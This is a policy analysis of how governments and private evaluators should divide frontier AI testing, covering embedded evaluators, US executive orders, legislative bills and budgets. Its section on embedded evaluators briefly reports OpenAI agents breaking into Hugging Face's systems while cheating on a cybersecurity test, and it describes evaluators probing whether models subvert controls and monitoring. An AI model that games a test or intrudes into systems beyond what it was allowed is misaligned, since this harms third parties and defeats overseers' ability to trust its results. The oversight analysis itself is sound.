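2. **Efficiency.** Officials then ask who has the staff, skill and access, or could build them soonest. A large number of tests that involve no secrets favors private auditors.
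3. **Suitable auditors.** The answers determine which kind of auditor fits. Public bodies have clearances and legal powers but are slow to adapt. Auditors whom the developer picks are flexible, but they have a reason to be lenient because they want the developer to hire them again. The developer's own staff know the product best and have the largest stake in the result.

For AI models, the division of work depends largely on how deeply a tester has to examine the model. In a black-box test, the tester sees only what goes into the model and what comes out, as a customer would. A white-box test examines the model's internal workings, and a gray-box test falls somewhere between.

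Stein and colleagues want governments directly involved in tests that use sensitive information, need gray-box or white-box access, and concern critical risks such as those to national security. They suggest a joint team of officials, appointed experts and senior people from the developer. Even a slow public body might keep up, because so few companies make frontier models.

They would leave three other kinds of work largely to private auditors under public oversight: governance audits, which check whether a company manages its risks properly; security audits, which check whether outsiders could steal its models or data; and black-box question sets. They reason that governance and security audits are already routine in other industries, and that most of the information involved would not harm the public if it leaked.

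That reasoning is weakest for security. A report on how to steal a frontier model would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Stein and colleagues describe security audits of AI developers as sensitive and make an exception for "certain kinds of security audits", but they don't specify which. In their nuclear case, public bodies judge the cybersecurity evidence, which looks like the better precedent for a company whose model weights a hostile state would want to steal.

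A more general problem with learning from the nine industries is that the study describes who inspects but did not measure whether the inspections work. It assumes that a system suited to its industry's conditions is a good one, so it gives a poor system that has survived for decades as much weight as a good one.

The scores also don't establish how critical AI is. Stein and colleagues score it from 1.7, a little above financial securities, to 2.86, above nuclear cybersecurity. Following the same three steps, someone who thinks catastrophic misuse is unlikely can assign most of the work to private auditors, while someone who thinks it is likely would need a public body with hundreds of staff, by the study's rough estimate.

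In aviation, medicine and nuclear cybersecurity, officials first learned from years of access to companies, then wrote clearer standards, and could then pass some of the work to private auditors. This suggests that governments should run difficult AI tests now, even if they plan to hand them over later. A government that contracts out everything at the start may never learn enough to judge the auditors it hires.

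### Who should design a test

Thurnherr and colleagues adapt the three-step logic to the design of tests. They describe four routes:

| Route | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Government designs the test | Protects secrets and is independent | Expensive, and outside evaluators learn little |
| Government and hired experts design it together | Adds specialist skill while officials keep control | Expensive, and takes coordination |
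| Outsiders design it with a grant | Leaves room to experiment, and several groups can repeat the work | Officials can't easily check quality |
| The developer designs it | Cheap and expert | The developer has a stake in the result |

DualChem followed the joint route.

The memo lists nine criteria for choosing among the routes. Some concern the risk, including the expertise it requires, whether designers need classified information, how urgent the test is, and whether designers want to prevent the harm as much as the public does. Others concern the method, including its cost, the technical skill and model access it needs, and how easily someone else can verify that it works.

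The memo is right that officials applying these criteria can easily overestimate the need for secrecy and underestimate the access that test designers need for open-weight models. A biology test can measure how well a model troubleshoots ordinary laboratory methods, and people can write such a test without a security clearance. Criminals will be able to retrain an open-weight model, so test designers have to be able to retrain it too.

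Officials first list everyone with the skill, access, clearance and money to design the test. They then ask which of them would produce a good test fastest and which are independent enough for a risk this serious. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, officials also ask whether the government could detect a test that didn't work, and how long that would take. This last question is the memo's best addition to the three-step logic, because a conflict of interest does less damage when someone else can check the work.

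Often too few people are able to do the evaluations, so the memo proposes twelve measures to build a market of evaluators. Governments could publish free testing software, as UK AISI has done with Inspect. They could give researchers grants and computing power, set standards for documenting tests, and announce which tests they expect to want. They could also accredit evaluators and, for a few years, take on some of their legal liability. Part of the aim is to keep the field going if a government institute loses its funding.

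The memo also suggests that governments negotiate access to models on the evaluators' behalf. An evaluator who gets access through the government has less reason to please the developer. It's a good idea, but the British and American institutes depend on the developers' goodwill for their own access, so they have little to bargain with. The EU AI Office, which has legal powers, is better placed to do this.

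### Five tests under both schemes

The next table applies both schemes to five tests. The hacking test is a worked example from the memo, and the other entries are extrapolations from the two schemes.

| Test | Three-step logic: who runs and judges it | Oxford memo: who designs it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of nuclear weapons | Government | Government |
| Cyberattack ability | Government, with experts it appoints | Several outside groups with public funding, and developers |
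| Safeguard strength | Government, with experts it appoints | Outside groups, with access that the government negotiates |
| Emotional dependence | No clear answer | Researchers with public grants |
| General ability | Private evaluators under public oversight | Private evaluators or developers |

The schemes agree on nuclear weapons because the most important information is classified. A private evaluator without clearances couldn't even write the questions.

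Stein and colleagues and the memo disagree about who should test models for hacking risks. Stein and colleagues favor government because of the severity of the risk and the sensitivity of what testers might find. The memo recommends that governments fund several outside groups and perhaps also require developers to build tests that others can verify. It notes that plenty of people outside government understand cybersecurity, that most of the information is unclassified, and that a black-box test needs no special access.

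Separating the jobs would resolve part of this disagreement, since outsiders could design a hacking test for the government to run and judge. But designers have to try a test on capable models to see whether it works, and a good hacking test produces working attacks, which the outside group may not be able to keep secure. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, they probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A government that takes the memo's route for hacking should also budget for its contractors' security.

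When safeguards are tested, anyone with access to the model can check a claimed jailbreak by trying it, but they can't check a claim that the model has none. A developer's own tests are therefore believable when they find a weakness, but much less so when they don't. The memo's reasoning supports having several groups attack the same safeguards, while Stein and colleagues worry that a successful attack is a set of instructions for misuse. An official can address both points by having the groups report successful attacks privately to the government and the developer.

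The three-step logic doesn't clearly settle who should assess emotional dependence. The risk is uncertain and slow to study, which favors an independent public tester, but nothing about it is secret and the relevant experts are social scientists. The memo's criteria favor grants to researchers. Whoever does the work will need the developer's conversation logs. The developer shouldn't assess the risk itself, because it can profit from users who keep coming back.

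Both schemes leave tests of general ability mostly to private parties. Outsiders can rerun these tests cheaply, and someone should do so occasionally because a developer's results can be far more favorable than an outsider's, as DeepSeek's were.

### Stakes, money and politics

Developers have practical advantages in testing their own models. They have the model months before anyone else, know how they trained it, and can run as many tests as they like. But a bad result can delay a product, and a developer that finds a problem can decide not to look further. Stein and colleagues compare this with oil companies' research on climate change, where the companies that learned the most had little incentive to share what they found.

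Hiring an outside auditor is an obvious remedy, but it has failed in financial auditing. American law requires publicly traded companies to hire a private auditor. The energy company Enron hired Arthur Andersen, which also sold it consulting services, and collapsed in 2001 after hiding its losses and debts. Stein and colleagues say the auditors withheld information in that scandal, and cite this as a reason for governments to demand access to what auditors know as well as what companies know.

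Arthur Andersen had the skill and access to find the problem, but it risked losing a client if it reported it. AI testing may be even more vulnerable to this conflict of interest, because accountants at least had detailed rules that others could check their work against. Evaluators of AI models have few such rules, so one who was lenient with a developer could more easily explain the leniency as a difference of opinion.

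Funding has become less of a problem for some evaluators. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is several times CAISI's yearly funding, as given in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Access to models is harder to replace than money, and developers can still withdraw it from evaluators that embarrass them. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes how METR relied on developers in its early years for informal access to models and free computing.

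An evaluator's ownership can also create a conflict of interest. Scale serves both companies and governments, and Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49 percent of it in 2025. Meta's stake matters little when Scale writes chemistry questions for the government to interpret, but it would matter much more if Scale were judging a model from Meta or one of its competitors.

Governments can handle secrets, and the public has more reason to accept their judgment on a risk that everyone shares. But politics can limit a government evaluator's influence and its freedom to publish, even when it is independent of developers. According to Transformer, the American center seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the administration's order took it offline, but the results had little influence on the decision. In June 2026, the administration also stopped the center from publishing its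 assessments, although the center's joint report on Kimi K3 came out the next month.

Even so, a government short of staff should give up judging results last, because judging can take a small share of the staff time. Suppose, for illustration, that a hacking test takes 80 staff-weeks to design, six to run on each model, and one to judge each result. Testing 10 models would take 150 staff-weeks, including only 10 for judging.

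A government that did only the judging would have to trust the evaluator's records unless it reran the test on some models chosen at random. If the evaluator had understated the danger of two of the 10 models, rerunning two would have a 38 percent chance of including at least one of them, and rerunning five would have a 78 percent chance. With five reruns, the government would spend 40 staff-weeks, still little more than a quarter of the full workload. If the evaluator didn't know which models the government would check, it would have a reason to be careful with all of them.

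Rerunning a test can't reveal a fault in its design, because the government would repeat the fault. At least one official has to understand the test well enough to criticize it, and that skill is hard to learn without having built a test.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The largest change in private evaluation in 2026 was a move toward placing evaluators inside AI companies. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Several developers also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

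*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the private evaluator Apollo Research, makes the case for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. Pre-release testing by governments has the same limitation.

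Anthropic gave the most access to METR. Six METR employees have desks and computers at the company and can use roughly the same internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' design. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted text.

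Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is setting up three levels, and evaluators at the lowest need its approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. An official should give much less weight to a favorable review from this level, because Anthropic could have blocked publication of an unfavorable one.

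Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The most important difference is that bank examiners work for the state and the bank doesn't choose them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

Anthropic chose a business partner, the consulting firm Accenture, as an evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work, and the two have run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that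 embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic's money, but having many other clients didn't prevent Arthur Andersen's audit failures at Enron.

OpenAI announced its first four assessors on November 16, 2026. Their tasks, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the evaluators' own statements describe them, are narrower than the word "embedded" suggests:

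- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its statement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to subvert the company's controls.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) and will test the company's monitoring.
- Transluce, another private evaluator, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
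- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the program falls short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. He thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused, which is some evidence of its independence, but an evaluator that a developer might buy has an unusual reason to impress that developer.

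The rules on talking to staff drew the most criticism. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

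Apollo's terms on publication are better. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers will at least know where the gaps are.

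Formal terms may not be enough if employees are afraid to talk to outside evaluators. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, OpenAI dismissed three employees shortly before the agreements, and two of them believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way the dismissals may make colleagues afraid to talk.

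These programs replace less government work than they seem to. Most of them examine whether models misbehave during training and internal use. Apart from SecureBio's review, they have little to do with whether a criminal could use a model to make a weapon, and none of the evaluators' announced tasks covers emotional dependence. The programs could still save effort if governments received the full, unredacted findings, which a government could ask for as a condition of its own agreements with developers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators try to confirm or refute specific safety claims by the developer, a format that officials could use directly.

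### Licensing private auditors

Developers can withdraw from any of these arrangements. Lawmakers have proposed to change that by licensing auditors, requiring developers to use them, or both.

The draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have the American testing center license and oversee private "independent verification organizations". Frontier developers would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. By the summer of 2026 the sponsors had not introduced the bill. Transformer reported that a provision overriding state laws had left the bill almost no chance of passing in that Congress, although lawmakers might take up the section on auditors separately after the November elections.

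An audit that a developer can ignore has some value if the public sees it. If only the developer sees such an audit, it changes a decision only when the developer was already willing to listen, and most developers like that would probably have hired an evaluator anyway.

California legislators have proposed a different incentive. SB 813, in its 2025 form, would let the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models, and a certified developer could use the certificate as a defense if sued over harm. That gives developers a strong reason to take part, but also to look for the most lenient certifier, so the scheme depends on the Attorney General's willingness to remove bad ones. AB 1405, a more modest California bill from 2025, would require AI auditors to enroll with a state agency and would let people report misconduct by them.

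Thurnherr and colleagues prefer voluntary accreditation, at least at first, because it lets a government endorse good evaluators without excluding the rest from a very small field. The argument for compulsory licensing is that a developer could otherwise hire an unaccredited evaluator and present the result as an independent audit. Compulsory licensing makes more sense once there are agreed standards to test applicants against.

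Neither approach deals with the conflict of interest if developers still choose and pay their auditors. Stein and colleagues suggest a pool of auditors appointed for their expertise and funded by both public money and industry fees. If the government appointed them, auditors would gain nothing by being lenient with a developer. But the pool would be very small now. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a strict rule against prior dealings with developers would exclude METR, Apollo and most others who know how to do the work. A workable rule could allow past research with a developer, require evaluators to disclose it, and ban consulting contracts and shareholdings during an audit and for some time afterward. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* already includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so legislators could start from those terms and have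 a public body enforce them.

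## Choosing the government body that does the work

Officials have to choose which government body will do the testing that they don't leave to outside organizations. The choice matters because a test is wasted if its result never reaches decision-makers, and because outsiders may not believe a result from an agency with a stake in it.

### Five possible homes

A government could put its testers in a science and standards agency, an intelligence agency, a department with weapons laboratories, a regulator, or the office of its president or prime minister. The table gives a rough judgment of each option, with a real body as an example.

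| Home | Expertise | Access to secrets | Independence | Openness | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science body (NIST) | Strong on measurement and AI testing | Partial, through other agencies | No use of its own for the models, but political appointees control it | High by custom | Moderate |
| Intelligence agency (NSA) | Strong on hacking, weaker elsewhere | High | Free of developers, but has its own uses for the models | Low | Fast, if it has enough cleared staff |
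| Weapons laboratories (US Energy Department) | Strong on nuclear weapons and some biology | High | Has a computing agreement with developers | Mixed | Moderate |
| Regulator (EU AI Office) | General, with a small testing unit | Can demand company secrets but holds few state secrets | Doesn't depend on developers' goodwill | Mixed | Slow, because of legal steps |
| Head of government's office (White House) | Few testers of its own | High | Lowest | Low | Fastest to act |

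An intelligence agency is a natural choice for testing how well models can hack, because its staff hack professionally. That work also gives the agency its own uses for a model that hacks well, so it isn't a disinterested judge of whether the government should have early access to one. It also has little reason to employ people who understand fraud victims or lonely teenagers.

The US Energy Department's laboratories design nuclear weapons and hold the secrets needed to test a model's knowledge of them. They can also publish on sensitive subjects, as Los Alamos did with its trial of novices in a biology laboratory. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving the American testing center to the department, partly because it has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The agreement would help with computing power, but the department would be judging models made by its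 business partners.

The EU AI Office is the only one of the five with binding powers over developers. It can evaluate a model when a developer's answers fall short or when it is investigating a risk to the whole Union, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. It must first consult a board of member states, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing. Those experts could greatly help its small evaluation unit, but they would not solve the problem of access to secret information, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and national agencies hold most of Europe's knowledge about weapons.

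Legal power may also make developers less candid. A company might tell an adviser about a weakness that it would hide from a body that can fine it. But voluntary cooperation can end suddenly, as UK AISI discovered when the White House asked American companies to withhold their models. A regulator with few testers and an institute with many would do better together than alone, if the institute could tell developers exactly what it would pass on to the regulator.

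### What Executive Order 14409 says

The United States has divided the work among several of these bodies. Executive Order 14409, which the White House issued on June 2, 2026, puts national security agencies in charge of measuring models' hacking ability. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model.

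The order gives the final determination to the NSA's director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others in the Department of War. The wording is ambiguous, because "such a determination" follows a phrase about setting the threshold and could refer only to that. The usual reading is that the director decides which models are covered. Rosen and O'Brien read it this way in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a collection of comments from a Washington think tank.

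NIST has a smaller role. The three agencies consult its parent department on the design of the benchmark, but the NSA's director doesn't have to consult NIST about the determination. The order doesn't mention the testing center.

The same agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners"
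- work with the government to choose those partners

The 30 days come before the model goes to trusted partners, which are organizations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that receive it before the public does. Press accounts often say the 30 days come before public release, which understates how much warning officials could get. If a developer plans to give a model to partners on July 1 and to everyone else on August 15, the government's access could begin on June 1, 75 days before the public release. The order doesn't specify whether officials can continue testing after the partners get the model, or when the period would begin if a developer had no partners and released straight to the public.

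Nothing in that section of the order authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models, but it leaves the government's powers under other laws unchanged. Ten days later, the administration used export controls against Anthropic's newest models.

Researchers quoted by Rosen and O'Brien welcomed the order but found gaps in it. It covers only hacking, so a model that is much better at biology than at cyberattacks might not receive the label. They also want the NSA to consider models that companies keep for internal use, which may be the most capable. One of them, Theo Bearman, expects the government to use a model for its own defense during the 30 days in which it tests the model. Both jobs could then require the same cleared staff.

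### One agency that sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. This slightly overstates the director's role, since the order has three agencies build the benchmark together. But all three belong to the same administration, and people outside government can't see the benchmark.

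If the benchmark tested the wrong skills, the agency might give a dangerous model a low score and cite it as evidence that the model was harmless. Developers would also have trouble contesting a wrong label, because the order lets agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

The federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centers work mainly for the government, and their agreements with sponsoring agencies restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from developers. The agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in the federal program for approving cloud services.

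The federation concedes that another assessor would take more time and money, but considers this manageable because the centers already work under defense contracts. Whether it is manageable depends on what the centers would assess. If they reviewed each model separately, a hypothetical 10-day review would use a third of the 30 days. Bearman notes that private evaluators already struggle to reach firm conclusions in the time developers give them. If the centers reviewed only the benchmark and its threshold, and repeated the review whenever the NSA changed either, they would take no time from testing any model. The second arrangement looks better because a fault in the benchmark affects every model the agency tests.

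These centers would be more independent of developers than of the government. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, pays for much of their work and would also appoint them. They could catch a technical error but might be slow to criticize their main customer in public.

### The American testing center in 2026

The center inside NIST, now called CAISI, has good testers but little say in what the government does with their findings. In April 2026, the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that observers attributed this partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, was in the job by early May, when *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) quoted him on the center's new agreements with developers. That month, the Commerce Department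 removed the description of those agreements from its website without explanation.

Fall resigned in July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as the center's acting director, and it still had no permanent head in November, according to ABC News. An acting director who also runs NIST has less time to argue for the center in meetings with more powerful agencies.

The administration's decisions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models show how little influence the center had. The Commerce Department, which houses the center, formally imposed the export controls in June. But Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, his former AI adviser David Sacks, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Transformer also cites a Politico list of the officials who weighed in when the White House first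 responded to Mythos. The list includes the Commerce Secretary and one of his under secretaries, but nobody from the center.

Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, and he held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. It was Bessent and Wiles who later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. The center also played only a marginal part in the administration's decision to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

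This account comes from one news outlet, which relied partly on anonymous sources and other press reports. It also doesn't show that the center's tests were poor, since the center could have given excellent advice to people who were deciding on other grounds, such as trade or their opinion of the company.

### When the center stopped publishing

Sources disagree about when the center stopped publishing and how much it withheld. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told the center to pause its public reports on model reviews while they implemented the executive order. Senator Ted Budd (2026), who wrote to the White House about the pause on June 26, dates the Journal's report to June 9. In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press story saying that the center had stopped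 publishing its research and that Congress began asking why in August, although Budd had asked two months earlier.

The center kept publishing on Chinese models after June 9. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated July 8. UK AISI and CAISI released a joint report on Kimi K3 on July 23, and NIST updated it on August 12. The text of the joint report gives the results of the leading American models only as a group.

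The June instruction most likely stopped reports on American models and exempted Chinese ones, at least until mid-August. The center still published some material after that. A NIST news list includes guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, which the center issued under the name it took in the autumn.

Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained in August that the center no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although under the administration's own AI plan it was supposed to publish such evaluations "as appropriate". The Kimi K3 report, which covers only hacking, is consistent with his complaint.

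Budd supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let the center publish where possible. He argued that the center's reports help other researchers and that the center has used them to warn businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. His argument also applies to American models. A hospital choosing between a Chinese model and an American one needs to know the weaknesses of both. A government that reports only on foreign models also gives people reason to suspect that it is protecting domestic companies.

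### Closer to the president

In October 2026 the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official said that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made decisions on AI. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center.

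ABC News, citing two former officials, reported in November that the White House arrangement was informal. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

The Mythos decision lends some support to that second view, because people at the White House made it and the center was not based there. Influence over such decisions could greatly change what a test is worth, as some invented numbers show. In the earlier example of a possibly dangerous model, a perfect test was worth $80 million if officials always acted on the result. If they acted on only 20 percent of the warnings from a distant science agency, the test would be worth $16 million. Suppose instead that the testers worked in the White House, where political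 staff suppressed half of their warnings and officials acted on 80 percent of the rest. The test would then be worth $32 million. The White House would be the worse place for the testers only if its staff suppressed more than three-quarters of the warnings.

This calculation favors the White House too much because it counts only one decision. Developers, businesses and foreign governments also act on test results, and they would discount results from an office they considered political. Developers might also share less with it. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's cuts to agencies and its openness to outside interests have already damaged trust in its oversight of AI.

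Closeness to the president also doesn't guarantee that officials will listen. On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names four leaders: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who is in charge; the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and the head of the federal personnel office. Of their agencies, only the trade commission protects consumers. The four report to Trump and Wiles. None of them comes from the Commerce Department, so the center's officials could work in the White House and still have no seat in the group that coordinates AI policy.

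### How Britain combines the two

UK AISI is part of an ordinary ministry, but it has close ties to the intelligence agencies and the prime minister. Transformer reports that AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director in September 2025. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

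These ties haven't stopped the institute from publishing. In its detailed December report on its hardest cyber test, it disclosed a mistake it had made in building the test. Britain has brought people with access to secrets and to the prime minister into a body that publishes its work, while the United States has given the equivalent decisions to bodies that mostly don't.

Transformer also compares the documents that developers publish alongside new models. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's documents for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that the American center found. This is weak evidence about the quality of the two teams, because the British team is several times larger, developers choose what to include, and some of the American center's findings may be classified.

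The British arrangement depends heavily on the people involved. Leung's two jobs give the institute direct access to the prime minister, but her successor might have only one of them. No law protects the institute's independence, and in 2025 a minister announced its new name and narrower focus in a single speech. An American official could copy the shared appointment without waiting for Congress, but the next president could undo it just as quickly.

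### Secrecy and outside checking

Keeping parts of a cyber benchmark secret has benefits beyond stopping models from learning the answers. A developer that knew the exact threshold could adjust a model to score just below it, and publishing a test that used unrepaired software flaws would help criminals.

But secrecy also makes bad tests harder to challenge. Outsiders could dispute the American center's estimate of how far DeepSeek lagged because the center had described its tests. Nobody without a clearance can challenge the NSA's benchmark in the same way. Rosen and O'Brien point out that the order doesn't even specify what factors will determine the threshold.

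The case for secrecy is strongest for the tasks and the details of working attacks, and much weaker for the general method, the number of models tested, and the benchmark's error rate. Officials could publish these last three while withholding the tasks, and could hold back a finding about a particular weakness until the developer had fixed it.

People with clearances could check the rest. Joe O'Brien proposes a reserve of AI experts whom the government would clear in advance and call on in an emergency. Between emergencies, they could review the benchmark. Unlike staff at the federally funded centers, many of them could have careers that don't depend on the Pentagon. But they might work for developers, so the government would have to exclude anyone with a stake in the result.

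Outside checking matters more when officials use a result to restrict a model than when the result leads only to private advice that a developer can test for itself, because a mistake in restricting models could make a company lose much of its business or leave the public exposed. A government that keeps its benchmark secret should therefore be slower to base penalties on it.

A government that gave all its testing to an intelligence agency would accept the drawbacks of secrecy even for work that didn't need it, such as studying emotional dependence on AI, and that work probably wouldn't get done at all. The hacking benchmark and the most sensitive weapons tests belong with agencies that hold the relevant classified information. The remaining tests fit better in a science body that publishes its work and has a few staff with security clearances who can work on both kinds of tests.

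### Bills to secure or move the center

No law establishes the American center, so an administration can reorganize it at will. The main attempt to change this is H.R. 9363, the U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on June 18 with sponsors from both parties. The House Science Committee approved it a week later. Members put off deciding whether to raise the center's funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

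The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would keep the center inside NIST and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Its director would have to be included in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. These provisions would have addressed the center's exclusion from the Mythos decision fairly directly, though officials could still have ignored its advice.

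The substitute would also require the center to publish a definition of the AI systems it covers, in contrast to the NSA's classified threshold. The center could run classified or unclassified tests under voluntary agreements, but it would have no regulatory power. No government, federal or local, could regulate an activity using what a company told the center about it. This restriction is the opposite of the European approach. It should encourage companies to be frank, but it could also leave a regulator unable to act on a danger that another part of the government already knew about.

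The bill would do less to prevent a repeat of the events of 2026 than its supporters might hope. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, and the bill does not protect the director from removal, so an administration could still dismiss one after four days. The director would decide whether to publish assessments, but would report to officials who might want to prevent publication. The law would also expire after five years.

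Transformer describes the bill as calling for a study of moving the center out of NIST, but the substitute only permits a study, and only of moves within the Commerce Department. Some lawmakers have discussed putting the center in the Energy, War or State departments instead, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with testing for danger. The War Department would have its own conflict, since it wants to use the most capable models.

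The bill concentrates on national and economic security. The House Science Committee record shows that Representative Valerie Foushee withdrew an amendment to add child safety assessments, and that the committee adopted one on tracking AI that does its own research. If the bill passed in this form, the center could assess other harms to the public, but Congress would not have asked it to.

Obernolte also cosponsored U.S. Congress' *H. R. 8516* (2026), a broad AI bill by Representative Ted Lieu with a section on the center. His draft Great American AI Act would move the center out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and would let it license private auditors. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft would also let the center pay technical experts more than the usual government limits allow.

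The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would make testing mandatory and assign it to the NSA. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the agency access before first releasing a covered model or deploying a substantially modified one. The agency would test for chemical, biological, radiological and hacking risks. It would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deployment.

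Gottheimer argues that private evaluators lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews. His bill would have the Commerce Department write the rules and the NSA apply them, which partly answers the objection to one agency doing both. But the NSA would still help write the rules. Its judgments would also carry far more weight than under the executive order, so an error in a secret test would do more damage. The bill would let a developer go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This protects companies from endless delay, but a shortage of testers could let a dangerous model through.

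All these bills will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027 unless they pass. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the party's plans for AI are still unclear. Some incoming Democratic committee leaders have been lobbying against a special panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

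## Setting the budget and finding the money

Congress gave the American testing center $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Proposals for its future budget range from $20 million a year to more than $150 million. Most of the difference comes from what each author expects the center to do.

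### What governments spend now

The center had about $15 million to spend in 2026, including half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays to upgrade federal agencies' computer systems. In 2024, the fund set a minimum repayment of half of each new investment, and it has favored full repayment since May 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026). The center may therefore have to repay $5 million or more.

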